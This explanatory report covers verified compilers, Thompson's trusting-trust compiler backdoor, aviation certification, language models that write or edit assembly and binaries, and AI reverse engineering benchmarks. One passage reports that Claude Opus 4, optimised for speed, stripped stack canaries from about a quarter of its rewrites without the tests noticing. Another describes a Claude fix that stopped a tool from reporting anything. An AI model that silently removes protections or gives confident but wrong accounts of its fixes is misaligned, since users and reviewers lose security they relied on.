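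*CompCertELF* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) replaces CompCert's outside assembler with a verified one that produces object files in ELF, the standard format on Linux. The work took a little more than a person-year and nearly 23,000 lines of Rocq. It supports only 32-bit x86 and part of the ELF format, and linking a program with the C library still requires GNU's unproved linker. Users must also still trust the OCaml compiler, Rocq and the unproved parts of the front end.

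CakeML also removes the need to trust the parser, the extraction step and the outside compiler, because its theorem covers the whole path from program text to bytes and it compiles itself inside HOL4. Its developers have targeted a verified processor called Silver. They still rely on HOL4 and on their definition of the source language, and CakeML does not produce standard object files that a linker could combine.

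### Undefined behaviour and timing

Even if every item in the table were free of errors, a correct compiler would still translate a faulty program into equally faulty machine code, and its theorem would guarantee nothing about what the program does after undefined behaviour occurs.

Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018), in *CompCert*, illustrate the second point with a program that writes the number 1 just past the end of a two-element array. The machine code does not check the bounds. The write might land in unused space, and the program would finish normally. It might overwrite the return address, so that the processor continues at address 1, with unpredictable results. Or the compiler might delete the write because nothing reads the array. CompCert's theorem permits all three outcomes. MTU, an engine manufacturer that uses CompCert, therefore also runs Astrée, an analyser that can prove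 that a C program contains no such errors.

CompCert's theorem does not cover running time. MTU's software has to meet deadlines, so a separate tool calculates an upper bound on its running time from the machine code.

In cryptography, a program's running time can reveal a secret. Suppose a program checks a 16-byte authentication code against the correct one, byte by byte, and stops at the first mismatch. An attacker who can time it precisely learns how many leading bytes are right, and can then find the whole code in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts, instead of up to 2¹²⁸. Programmers therefore write the loop to always compare all 16 bytes. But a compiler may put the early exit back, since the program's output stays the same.

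Real compilers make changes of this kind. In 2024 the cryptographer Antoon Purnal showed that Clang, LLVM's C compiler, had turned deliberately branch-free code in an implementation of the encryption scheme Kyber into a branch that depended on secret data. Purnal recovered a key from the timing difference.

A compiler proof can address the problem if its theorem covers it. Gilles Barthe, Sandrine Blazy and colleagues proved in 2020 that a modified CompCert preserves a property called constant time. If the source program's branches and memory addresses do not depend on secrets, the machine code's do not either. This rules out the early exit and the Kyber branch, but not instructions whose running time on some processors depends on the numbers they operate on.

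### A backdoor that no source code contains

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described another gap in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It arises because people usually write a C compiler in C and compile it with an earlier version of itself. An attacker can exploit this in three steps:

1. Add a rule to the compiler's source that recognises the login program and inserts a backdoor, such as a second password that always works.
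2. Add another rule that recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both rules.
3. Compile this source, install the resulting binary, and delete both rules from the source.

The source is now clean, but the installed binary still has both rules and puts them into the new binary when it compiles that source. Someone could read every line of source code for the login program and the compiler without finding the backdoor.

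Compiler proofs don't remove this risk. CompCert is built with an OCaml compiler, and if that compiler's binary contained a rule for recognising CompCert, it could insert any code into the CompCert binary. CakeML avoids an outside compiler for its own code, but HOL4, which checks its proofs, runs on software that also had to be compiled.

David A. Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, checks a suspect compiler binary, A, using a second compiler, T. First, T compiles A's source code to produce X. X's bytes differ from A's because T generates different code, but X should behave as the source says. X then compiles the same source. If A has not been tampered with, the output should match, bit for bit, the binary that A produces from its own source. If A contains Thompson's rules, the two will differ, unless T or the computer running the test contains a matching trick. T can be slow and basic,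 provided it compiles A's source correctly. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler applied the method to GCC, with Intel's compiler as T.

A match shows that the binary corresponds to its source code, which may still contain bugs or an openly written backdoor. Getting a match also requires deterministic compilation. Many builds are not deterministic because they record the time, the folder name or the order in which the disk lists files. Projects that practise reproducible builds remove these differences so that anyone can rebuild a published binary from its source and compare the bytes. This exposes tampering on the publisher's build machine, but not Thompson's attack if everyone rebuilds with the same corrupted compiler, which is why Wheeler's method needs a different compiler.

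### What aircraft regulators ask for

Aviation rules deal with unreliable compilers mainly by having developers check the compiled code. The main standard, DO-178C, has supplements and separate guidance on qualifying tools, according to AdaCore (2025), a maker of programming tools. That guidance is DO-330, and the supplement on formal methods is DO-333. The strictest requirements apply to level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic.

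DO-178C does not require a correct compiler. Developers must qualify a tool only if they use it to skip or reduce a check and don't verify the tool's output. They normally don't qualify the compiler, because they test the compiled program anyway. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own. If developers measure this on the source code, they must also trace the machine code back to the source and separately verify anything the compiler added, such as an array bounds check.

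Optimisation makes the tracing harder. Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues describe in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* how Airbus handled this under the previous standard, DO-178B. Its engineers draw flight control laws as diagrams of standard blocks, and a generator turns the diagrams into C. With optimisation off, the compiler translates each kind of block into predictable patterns of instructions. The engineers can verify those patterns instead of the code of every diagram, but the software runs more slowly. On about 3,600 diagrams resembling a real flight control program, CompCert reduced the calculated worst-case running time by 10.6% on average.

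DO-333 lets developers prove a property of the source code and count it as established for the machine code, if they can show that compilation preserves it. CompCert's theorem supplies most of that argument, and qualification has to cover the rest.

MTU did this under the nuclear standard IEC 60880, for the software that controls emergency diesel generators at nuclear power stations. As Kästner and colleagues describe, the proof covered compilation itself. A test suite and strict coding rules covered preprocessing, and a tool called Valex compared the final binary with CompCert's assembly. MTU could then switch on optimisation, which it had avoided as a risk. Its bound on the worst-case response time fell by 28%.

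Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi Function Computer New Generation* reports that CompCert was later qualified under DO-178C for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two turboprop airliners. The paper also presents a support kit from AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, as a way to cut certification costs further.

Regulators have not dropped system tests in return for proofs of the translation into machine code. Berard and Kreckel expect that Framatome will always have to validate the complete control system, however much of the translation it proves. They see proof as useful because Framatome's engineers run simulations and automatic checks on their diagrams, and the results apply to the reactor's computers only if the translation is correct.

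## Do learned models already write low-level code, and why can the model itself not be proved correct?

Large language models can already write working assembly and change the bytes of small binaries, but in most software work they write source code and an ordinary compiler translates it. How much of a compiler's correctness proof still applies depends on which part of the compiler's work the model takes over.

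| Arrangement | What the model receives | What it produces | What turns that into machine code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing source | A request in English | A program in C, Python or a similar language | A compiler or interpreter |
| Choosing passes | A program's source or IR | A list of optimisations to run | A compiler |
| Rewriting assembly | Assembly from a compiler | Faster assembly | An assembler |
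| Translating | Source or IR | Assembly | An assembler |
| Writing binaries | A request in English | Bytes | Nothing further |

Every theorem about a compiler still applies when a model writes the source code. If a model writes a C program and CompCert compiles it, CompCert's correctness proof covers that program like any other. The remaining doubt is whether the C program does what its user wanted. Models now routinely write source code. By June 2026, AI generated most of the code that Anthropic merged into its systems, according to Allwork.Space's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Coding Obsolete* (2026).

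Using a model to choose compiler passes is also fairly safe. Meta's LLM Compiler, from 2024, was trained on 401 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of LLVM IR and assembly, according to *ShieldedCode* (2026). *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes one of its tasks, predicting which sequence of passes would leave a program with the fewest instructions. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 studies, calls such a model a selector. A selector can pick only from options the compiler offers, so if each pass is correct, a bad choice makes the program slower or larger but doesn't change its meaning. If the options were CompCert's proved RTL-to-RTL passes, the guarantee would hold for any sequence the model chose, because refinement carries over from one pass to the next.

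In the other three arrangements the model writes the low-level code itself, and no compiler theorem applies to what it writes.

### Rewriting assembly

AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, learned by trial and error to build short sorting routines one assembly instruction at a time. It was not a language model. LLVM's C++ library adopted some of its routines. Routines this short are easy to check completely. If a routine only compares and moves three numbers, its behaviour depends only on their order. Three numbers have 13 possible orders, counting ties, so testing one example of each covers every case.

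Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCoder*, worked with longer programs, which had loops and averaged 130 lines of assembly. They compiled 8,072 C programs from programming contests with GCC at its `-O3` setting, and asked models to make the x86-64 assembly faster. Of the 23 models they compared, Claude Opus 4 did best on speed. Its rewrites passed all tests for 51.5% of the 200 evaluation programs, with an average speedup of 1.43 times. (A failed rewrite counts as 1, since a user could fall back on GCC's version.)

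The team then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by reinforcement learning. The reward for each rewrite was its speedup if it passed every test, and zero otherwise. Training raised the share of programs that passed from 61.4% to 95.0%, and the average speedup from 1.10× to 1.46×. The best version of LLM Compiler, which had not been trained for this task, reached 59.5% and 1.34×.

Some of the gains are real discoveries. One C function counts the 1s in a number by looping over its bits, and GCC translated the loop as written. Claude Opus 4 replaced it with `popcnt`, a single x86 instruction that does the same. But in roughly a quarter of its successful rewrites, Claude Opus 4 removed the stack canary, a value that the compiled program checks before a function returns to detect an overflow that has overwritten the stack. The tests, about nine per program, did not detect the removal.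 A checker that proved refinement would also accept it, because the canary makes a difference only after undefined behaviour.

These models improved assembly that a compiler had already produced, and they needed that assembly as input. When Wei and colleagues gave the trained model only the C program, without GCC's assembly, none of its output would assemble.

### Translating source or IR

Two studies from November 2025 directly measured how well models translate source code into assembly. In *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built CompilerEval, a test of 20 short C routines, such as matrix multiplication, image rotation and audio filters. Each model translated each routine 200 times, and the researchers ran the assembly and compared its results with those of code compiled by GCC and Clang. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the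 best of the four main models, succeeded in 27.85% of attempts on x86, 35.02% on ARM and 32.30% on RISC-V.

Most failures were obvious. Across the four models, the assembler reported 7,269 faulty instructions and thousands of wrong register names and duplicate labels, and 1,156 programs crashed because they accessed memory they weren't allowed to. Another 622 ran to the end but gave a wrong result. Checking only that a program assembles and runs would miss just these 622.

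In *QiMeng-NeuComBack*, Fang, Wen and colleagues (2025) had models translate programs from LLVM IR, so Clang had already done the parsing and type checking. Their harder test set has 151 loop-heavy programs. With up to two rounds of debugging, GPT-4o translated 3 of them correctly and DeepSeek-R1 translated 69, of which 33 ran faster than Clang's `-O3` code. DeepSeek-R1 then studied its own debugging sessions and wrote advice for itself, such as how to name local labels and when to clear the return register. On 25 held-out programs, this advice raised the number of correct translations from 11 to 16, and after further optimisation 14 of the 16 ran faster than Clang's code.

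"Correct" here again means that the output matched on the inputs tried. Fang and colleagues found that the original programs filled their arrays with constants, which can let wrong code pass. If every element of an array is 1, for instance, a loop that reads the wrong element still gets the right answer. They replaced the constants with pseudorandom numbers.

Newer models have done better than all of these. In *AI as a Compiler* (September 2026), Costa, Castes and colleagues had several generations of OpenAI's models translate a matrix multiplication directly into PTX, NVIDIA's assembly-like language. GPT-5.4's code ran at 73% of the speed of the ordinary compiler's code, and GPT-6 Astra was the first model whose code ran as fast as the compiler's.

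### From a request in English to bytes

The most ambitious arrangement has no source program. On the website behind llmtobinary's *an AI writes the machine code*, visitors describe a program in English and a model writes its bytes for ANMA-1, a virtual processor designed for AI to program. Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian (2026), in *ISA-Bench*, tested something close to this with 92 tasks from five programming games, each with its own unusual instruction set. One game has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is not positive. The best of 14 small open models, Gemma-4 31B, solved 23 tasks on the first attempt and 56 within five attempts. In the single-instruction game, 89% of first attempts did not follow the syntax. Pola and colleagues left out the large commercial models, which would probably do better.

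The strongest result with a current model is for editing. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?*, gave six models an ARM binary of about 1,500 bytes, written out as zeros and ones, with a short request in English, such as changing a threshold from 56 to 84 or adding a guard against division by zero. The model had no tools and one attempt, and had to answer with replacement bits. Five to eight hidden tests then checked whether the edited file worked.

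Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 98% of 500 runs, some of which included hints from the source code. Without hints, it solved 94 of 100 tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 48% of its runs, and the other four models in between 5% and 18%. Some features of the tasks made them easier. Every ARM instruction takes four bytes, so replacing one does not shift the rest, and nearly all the tasks that added new logic could use spare space after the function. Each task also corresponded to a one-line source change.

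Claude's errors were rare and small. In eight of its nine failures without a disassembler's listing, it used a signed test where the edit needed an unsigned one. For example, a program flags any number above 65, and the request is to flag numbers below 16 as well. A compiler can do both with one comparison, by subtracting 16 and checking whether the result, read as an unsigned number, is more than 49. For 10 the subtraction gives −6, which reads as 4,294,967,290 when unsigned, so the program flags it. Claude wrote the same subtraction and comparison but kept the old program's signed test, which differs from the unsigned one by a single bit of the instruction. Since −6 is not more than 49, the edited program does not flag 10.

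### Should source code disappear?

In February 2026 Elon Musk told a meeting at xAI, his AI company, that programming might end within the year. *Elon Musk coding was a top job for decades* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes him as saying, "The AI just creates the binary directly." He said source code would "probably" be unnecessary by the end of 2026 and that AI could make binaries much more efficient than any compiler's.

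By early December 2026 that had not happened. AI writes a large share of new software, but as source code. Chacón Sartori, reviewing earlier research in November, found no study in which a language model had itself edited an executable's bytes. Musk was more nearly right about efficiency, since models have beaten GCC and Clang on many small programs. But in both studies that showed this, a compiler had already done much of the work by producing the assembly or IR that the models started from.

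Nir Shavit, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a longer-term argument in MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026). He says AI-written code is readable today because models learned from code that people wrote. Chess and Go programs also began by imitating people, then trained against themselves until grandmasters could no longer explain their moves. Shavit expects code to develop similarly, with programs becoming "algorithmic objects" that people test from the outside, as physicists probe nature, while AI tools establish that they are correct and safe. He argues that code will no longer need to be readable, because the AI that wrote a program can always modify it later.

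Chess is an imperfect comparison because its rules determine who won, so a program can improve over millions of games without human judgement. A program that files tax returns has no such score unless someone writes one, and optimisation will sacrifice whatever the score leaves out. The stack canaries are a small example, since the researchers chose rewrites for speed and passing tests, neither of which measured protection against overflows.

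Critics of Musk's prediction object first to the cost. *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error*, in the newsletter engrlog, quotes Glauber Costa, the founder of the database company Turso, who points out that compiling is a solved problem and that processor time is cheaper than a model's tokens. In Chacón Sartori's study, each successful edit by Claude Opus 5.5 to a 1.5-kilobyte file cost about 5.5 cents. By engrlog's estimate, compiling the entire Linux kernel costs less than a dollar, the price of about 18 such edits. Costa adds that an AI better at compiling than today's compilers would write a new compiler and use that from then on. GPT-6 Astra did something similar when it added proved optimisations to CompCert.

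engrlog's other objection is that people check their intentions in the source. They review changes line by line, compare versions, trace a crash to a line, and compile the same text for a different processor. The blogger es617, who takes Musk's idea more seriously than most engineers do, separates AI-written source that people review, AI-written source that nobody reviews, and binaries without source. Unreviewed source is still there to audit after something goes wrong. With only a binary, version control, review and most analysis tools have nothing to work on.

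*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a developer whose plagiarism-detection tool had crashed. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function, rewrote it and submitted the change with a detailed explanation. The tool stopped crashing, but it also stopped reporting anything. The reviewer, who had written the function, knew that the recursion could never go deep and traced the crash to two file names that differed only in upper and lower case. Tests would have caught the broken tool even without the source code, but it took someone who could read the original function and knew why it was written that way to find out that it had been right.

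engrlog also held that a model could not produce correct binaries at all. Chacón Sartori's results have made that hard to maintain for small edits. The objections about cost and review do not depend on models being incapable, and better models leave the second one untouched.

### No rules to reason about

Models will probably keep improving at this. Could someone prove one correct and then trust everything it writes, as with CompCert?

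Each case of the stack machine's proof used one translation rule, such as the rule for sums. A language model contains no rule for addition that a proof could use. It splits its input into tokens and turns them into lists of numbers. It then combines these with billions of fixed numbers, called weights, to compute a score for every possible next token. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training adjusts the weights until the results tend to be good. The code a model writes for `(2 + 3) * 4` need not contain the code it writes for `2 + 3`, and a model that gets each part right separately may still get the whole wrong.

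When the model translates source code, the theorem is at least easy to state. Fang and colleagues treat the model as a function f with weights θ and require the assembly to mean the same as the source. For a proof about the model, this would have to hold everywhere:

for every source program P, ⟦f(P, θ)⟧ = ⟦P⟧

where the double brackets stand for what a program does. Nothing in principle prevents such a theorem from being true of a neural network. Someone could set the weights by hand so that the network carried out a compiler's rules, and prove that network correct rule by rule. Training doesn't produce networks of that sort.

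The statement is also false for the models tested so far, because one counterexample refutes a claim about every program. Leroy's definition of a verified compiler allows a translation to fail openly, so assembly that the assembler rejects need not count as a counterexample, but the 622 wrong results in CompilerEval do. A better model gives fewer counterexamples, but nobody could rule them out by trying every input. The number of possible inputs is finite, because a model accepts texts only up to some maximum length, but there are about 10¹⁹⁷⁸ texts of just 1,000 characters.

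*LEGO-Compiler* (2025) cuts a program into small blocks, has a language model translate each one, and joins the results. It correctly translated more than 99% of the programs in the ExeBench collection and 97.9% of those in AnsiBench. The paper also defines formally when translated blocks can be combined. This recovers part of the induction, because it corresponds to the step in the stack-machine proof that puts the two halves of a sum together. But the stack machine's rules guaranteed that the code for each half was right. The model's translation of a block has no such guarantee, so someone has to check each one.

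### What people can prove about neural networks

Researchers do prove theorems about trained networks, usually that an output stays within certain bounds for every input in some range. A toy network with two neurons shows how:

y = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 2 − x), for x between 0 and 3

Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2, so y is at most 4. This bound is proved but loose, because the two neurons never both output 2 at once. Splitting the input range at 1 and 2, where one of the neurons switches on or off, gives three simple cases, which show that the maximum of y is exactly 2. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases, and much of the research is about avoiding most of them.

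In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a solver for such problems, and applied it to networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. In one typical theorem, they proved that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for one piece of advice stays on the required side of a threshold.

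A language model is many millions of times larger, but size is only part of the difficulty. "Far away and much slower" and "below the threshold" each describe a range of numbers, whereas "the assembly means the same as the C program" describes a relation between two texts. That relation depends on the semantics of both languages and on thousands of tokens that the model picks one after another. Even with a solver fast enough for a model of this size, a proof would require some reason why the weights lead to the right tokens for programs of every shape. In a compiler, the translation rules provide the reason why the output is correct.

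### Is randomness the obstacle?

A more popular explanation is that compilers are deterministic and language models are not. Trail of Bits calls determinism the distinction that matters most, and es617 describes a change from deterministic machines writing code to stochastic ones. In *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, Loukides (2024) argues that source code is the layer of a system that reliably specifies what the software does, and that a prompt cannot take its place. Loukides calls this layer the "repository of determinism", a phrase borrowed from the programmer Kevlin Henney.

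Models do vary. Chacón Sartori sent Claude Opus 5.5 ten prompts of the kind it found hardest, six times each. It solved 17 of the 60, and eight of the ten prompts had both successes and failures. The cause is the way a model picks each token. It converts the scores z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / (exp(z₁/τ) + exp(z₂/τ) + …)

and draws at random. The number τ is the temperature. Since none of these probabilities is exactly zero, every possible text has some chance of appearing, wrong programs included. Costa and colleagues accordingly define their system's output as a sample from a distribution. A theorem that every possible output is correct fails at once for a model that samples this way.

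But the randomness is easy to remove. As τ approaches zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score. If the computer also does its arithmetic in the same order every time, the same prompt always gives the same code, so the model is a mathematical function, as a compiler is. That doesn't bring anyone closer to proving the model correct, because a deterministic model can still make mistakes. It might translate a function correctly but get it wrong whenever the variable x is renamed to n. The faulty subtraction rule in the stack machine was also deterministic, as were the errors that Csmith found in GCC and LLVM.

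A correct compiler doesn't have to be deterministic either. It could choose at random between `shl` and `lea` whenever it compiles a multiplication by eight. Its binaries would differ from one run to the next, but they would all refine the source. The proof would need one more case, for the second instruction.

Determinism has other uses, such as making bugs repeatable and builds reproducible. Loukides points out that setting the temperature to zero helps little with this in practice, because programmers keep changing their prompts and companies keep changing their models. Developers can avoid part of the problem by keeping the code a model produced instead of regenerating it.

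Trail of Bits' own example has little to do with randomness. The company asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate this C function into Python:

`int increment(int n) { return n + 1; }`

All three gave a Python function that returns `n + 1`. Trail of Bits objects that this changes the meaning. In C, the largest `int` on an ordinary PC is 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to it is undefined, while Python returns 2,147,483,648.

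By the C standard, the translation is therefore a correct refinement. Under CompCert's semantics, where signed numbers wrap around, the C function returns −2,147,483,648 and all three models were wrong. They would be wrong under both semantics if the function used `unsigned`. So whether the answer is right depends on the choice of semantics. Trail of Bits makes the related point that no translator can know whether the original programmer relied on a particular compiler's wrapping. Anyone proving a compiler correct has to settle such questions first, when defining the source language.

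### Requests in English

A request in English has no such definition. Trail of Bits gives the example "add error handling to this function", which could mean catching exceptions, checking the inputs, returning error codes or writing to a log. A model may choose a different meaning each time, and each choice could be reasonable.

Proving that a model turns every request into a correct binary requires first defining which behaviours count as correct for each request. The semantics of C does this for C programs with a finite set of rules, because the meaning of a program follows from the meanings of its parts. Nobody has such rules for English, and what people mean often depends on things they leave out. For example, "Delete the old log files" does not specify an age, and an administrator who has to keep records for seven years means something different from one whose disk is full. So "this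 model always does what it is asked" is too vague to be a theorem, however good the model is.

For a single request, the people involved can agree on a specification, for example that the program deletes every file more than 90 days old in one named folder and changes nothing else. This is precise enough to prove or refute that a given binary meets it.

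## Why is machine code hard to inspect, and do AI readers change that?

The most direct way to check that a binary deletes only files more than 90 days old is to read it. Security analysts call this reverse engineering, and they do it because malware and much commercial software come without source code. It used to be slow work for a few experts, but the best language models of 2026 can do much of it in minutes.

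### What compilation discards

A program that deletes old files might contain this C function, which counts the files older than 90 days in a record with room for 64 files:

```
struct folder { int age[64]; int owner; };

#define LIMIT 90   /* days; auditors ask for one quarter */

int count_old(const struct folder *f) {
    int n = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 64; i++)
        if (f->age[i] > LIMIT) n++;
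    return n;
}
```

A compiler could translate it into 26 bytes (addresses and bytes are in hexadecimal):

| Address | Machine code | Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | `48 8D 97 00 01 00 00` | `lea rdx, [rdi+256]` |
| 07 | `31 C0` | `xor eax, eax` |
| 09 | `83 3F 5A` | `cmp dword ptr [rdi], 90` |
| 0C | `7E 02` | `jle` to address 10 |
| 0E | `FF C0` | `inc eax` |
| 10 | `48 83 C7 04` | `add rdi, 4` |
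| 14 | `48 39 D7` | `cmp rdi, rdx` |
| 17 | `75 F0` | `jne` to address 09 |
| 19 | `C3` | `ret` |

When the function starts, `rdi` holds the record's address. The code stores the address 256 bytes after that in `rdx` and sets the count, `eax`, to zero. It then compares the number at `rdi` with 90, adds one to the count if the number is larger, advances `rdi` by four bytes, and repeats until `rdi` reaches `rdx`.

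The bytes still determine everything the function does, but all the names are gone, and so is the comment explaining the choice of 90. The variable `i` no longer exists either, because the compiled code advances an address instead of counting. The numbers could be ages, prices or temperatures. The only sign that they may be negative is `jle`, a jump for signed numbers. The loop has become a comparison and a backward jump, which a `while` loop or a `goto` could also have produced.

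The machine code also omits the array's length. A reader can work out that the loop examines 64 numbers, since 256 / 4 = 64, but not that the array ends there. If the programmer had typed `i <= 64` by mistake, a literal translation would contain 260 instead of 256 and would treat the owner's number as a 65th age. A reader could easily spot this mistake in the source, but in machine code a loop over 65 numbers looks as sensible as a loop over 64.

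Decompilers, such as the US National Security Agency's free tool Ghidra, translate machine code back into something like C, but they can't restore the information lost in compilation. Many source programs compile to the same machine code, so no tool can tell for certain which one was the original (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *SoK*, a review of AI decompilation). Ghidra gives functions and variables placeholder names such as `FUN_00130550` and `bVar49`. Optimisation makes the code even less like its source, for example by copying one function's body into others.

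### Finding the instructions and what they touch

The table above shows where each instruction starts, but a binary doesn't mark this. On x86, instructions are 1 to 15 bytes long. For example, if the processor starts at the first of the five bytes `B8 C1 E0 03 C3`, they are a single instruction that loads the number C303E0C1 into `eax`. If it starts one byte later, the remaining four bytes are `shl eax, 3` and `ret`, which multiply by eight and return. The bytes could also be data that the processor never executes. A disassembler that decodes a file from start to end may therefore decode data as instructions. One that follows the program's jumps avoids this, but it has to work out where the jumps go.

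Some jumps have no fixed destination. For a C `switch` statement, compilers often produce an instruction like `jmp [rcx+rax*8]`, which looks up entry `rax` in a table of addresses and jumps there. To list the possible destinations, a tool needs the table's length, but compilation discards array lengths. The tool can usually infer the length from a range check just before the jump, if there is one. When a program calls a function whose address it reads from memory, the destination is harder to resolve, because the address may depend on anything the program has done so far.

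Memory causes a similar problem. These three instructions write two numbers and read one back:

```
mov dword ptr [rdi], 1
mov dword ptr [rsi], 2
mov eax, [rdi]
```

If `rdi` and `rsi` hold addresses far apart, the result is 1. If they hold the same address, the result is 2. If `rsi` is one byte higher than `rdi`, the second write replaces three of the first number's four bytes and the result is 513. In C source, the types often rule out an overlap, because a pointer to an integer and a pointer to a floating-point number normally can't refer to the same object. An analyst who has only the machine code must work out every address the two registers can hold, or allow for all three results.

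A program can also write bytes into memory and then jump to them. Web browsers routinely do this to turn a page's JavaScript into machine code while the page is open. Malware and copy-protected software do it to hinder analysts, storing their code encrypted and decrypting it only when the program runs. In these cases, the file doesn't contain the executed instructions in readable form. An analyst can run the program and inspect its memory, but this reveals only the code that ran that time.

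### What Rice's theorem forbids

Better tools can reduce each of these difficulties, but a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits what any tool can do. If some programs have a particular property in their behaviour and others lack it, no single procedure can take any program, always finish, and always answer correctly whether that program has the property.

The proof for one property shows how the argument works. Suppose a procedure D could determine, for every program, whether it ever deletes a file. From any program P, we can build a program Q that runs P in a simulation with no access to real files, then deletes a real file if P finishes. Q deletes a file exactly when P finishes, so applying D to Q would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. If one could, somebody could write a program that applied the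 procedure to its own code and then did the opposite of the answer, running forever if the answer was "finishes" and stopping if it was "runs forever".

The theorem applies to source code as much as to machine code, so it isn't why machine code is harder to read. It also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, and a procedure could in principle go through them all, but a single gibibyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8,589,934,592 possible states.

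Rice's theorem allows proofs about particular programs. The function `count_old` always finishes, because `rdi` starts 256 bytes below `rdx` and rises by 4 each time, so the loop runs exactly 64 times. It also never changes memory, because none of its nine instructions writes to it. Both statements hold for every possible folder. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "unknown", or one that accepts only programs of a restricted form. For example, *Faultless* (2026) acknowledges that deciding whether two programs are equivalent is impossible in general, but presents a checker that does it for decompiled code. The checker requires each loop in one program to have a corresponding loop in the other.

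### Machine code without a compiler behind it

Compilers are at least predictable. GCC translates a `switch` statement or a division by ten in one of a few standard ways, and decompilers recognise many of these patterns. A compiler can also print the program as it stood after each pass and write debug information that links addresses to source lines and variables. Above all, a reader can compare the binary with its source program.

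A model that writes machine code from an English request provides none of this. It may keep values in unexpected registers, let two functions share code, or use a trick that no compiler uses. Decompilers can fail when code departs from the normal conventions for calling functions, according to Kohli and colleagues. The model could explain its code in comments, but somebody would have to check that the comments were true.

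In practice the difference may still be small, because language models' assembly probably resembles compilers' output. The models learned assembly largely from that output, and in the optimisation studies they started from it. But training that rewards only speed and correct results, as AlphaDev's did, does not favour familiar patterns.

### SRE-Bench

The strongest evidence that binaries are no longer hard to inspect comes from SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test. OpenAI reports in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model solved 88.0% of the challenges on a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%, respectively.

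The test in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) uses 19 new, private programs because a model may recognise a public program from its training data instead of analysing it. Reverse-engineering experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing them. The programs average about 16,900 lines of C, C++, Rust or Go. Compiling them with different settings gave 262 binaries, 128 of them with added protection against analysis, such as encrypted code.

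Each binary comes with six automatically graded tasks, and an agent solves the binary only if it completes all six. For a file compressor, the agent must decode archives in an unknown format, byte for byte. For a piece of simulated malware, it must undo the damage without harming the user's own data. Other binaries are network software, device firmware, and games with hidden behaviours to trigger. The agents have Ghidra and other professional tools. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) notes that both weak and strong models used such tools in nearly every run, so access to tools doesn't explain the differences in their results.

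Keeping the compressor secret made the task harder. When Spence and colleagues gave two older models a slightly modified version of gzip, a well-known public compressor, both solved all eight builds for two or three dollars each. On the same builds of the private compressor, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven, at more than ten times the cost per build, and GPT-5.5 solved only three.

Removing the names of functions and variables lowered the scores of the four weakest models by between 50% and 71%, but hardly changed Astra's. Optimisation made almost no difference to the four strongest models, although it is one of the main obstacles for human analysts. Protection reduced Claude Fable 5.1's average score from 5.33 tasks out of six to 0.32, but Astra's by only 0.10. Losing much of the information that compilation discards is therefore no longer a serious obstacle for the best AI reader.

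OpenAI's figures come from runs without safety restrictions or a spending limit. The customer version of Astra often refused the work on security grounds. It produced a gradable result for 181 of the 262 binaries and solved 149 of those, at an average of $13.50 and 18 minutes.

The 99.2% figure counts a binary as solved if the private grader marked any of four attempts correct. Of Astra's 1,048 attempts, 126 failed, and Astra produced both correct and incorrect solutions for 69 binaries. An analyst with four conflicting answers and no grader would have to work out which to believe, and Spence and colleagues did not test whether Astra could do that.

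Astra's results also varied with the kind of question. More than 99% of its single attempts on the file compressors solved everything. On the games, where it had to find behaviours that normal play never reaches, 68% did, and on the game written in Rust, 36% did. One likely reason is that an agent can tell when an archive has decoded properly but can't tell whether a game has another hidden behaviour left to find.

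Astra has also found faults in real products. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra reverse-engineered parts of an up-to-date mobile device and found that an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them.

### Decompilation by language models

An AI reader can also rewrite the machine code as C for a person to check. The results are far more readable than Ghidra's but often wrong. Kohli and colleagues tested published methods on 500 C functions, compiled for nine kinds of processor with various settings. The best method, Agent4Decompile, compiles its own output and uses the errors to improve it. It produced C that compiled and passed the tests in 58% of cases. Results got worse as compilers optimised more. In a smaller experiment with C++, Go, Rust, Fortran and Ada, a single attempt to recover code in the original language succeeded for 1% to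 13% of functions, compared with 47% for C. These experiments used fairly small open models such as Gemma 4 31B, and the leading commercial models would probably do better.

Decompiled code can also pass its tests and still behave differently from the original. In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) compared decompiled functions with their originals on many automatically generated inputs. Of 12,133 decompiled functions that had passed every test supplied with the standard collections, 4.9% behaved differently from the original on at least one new input.

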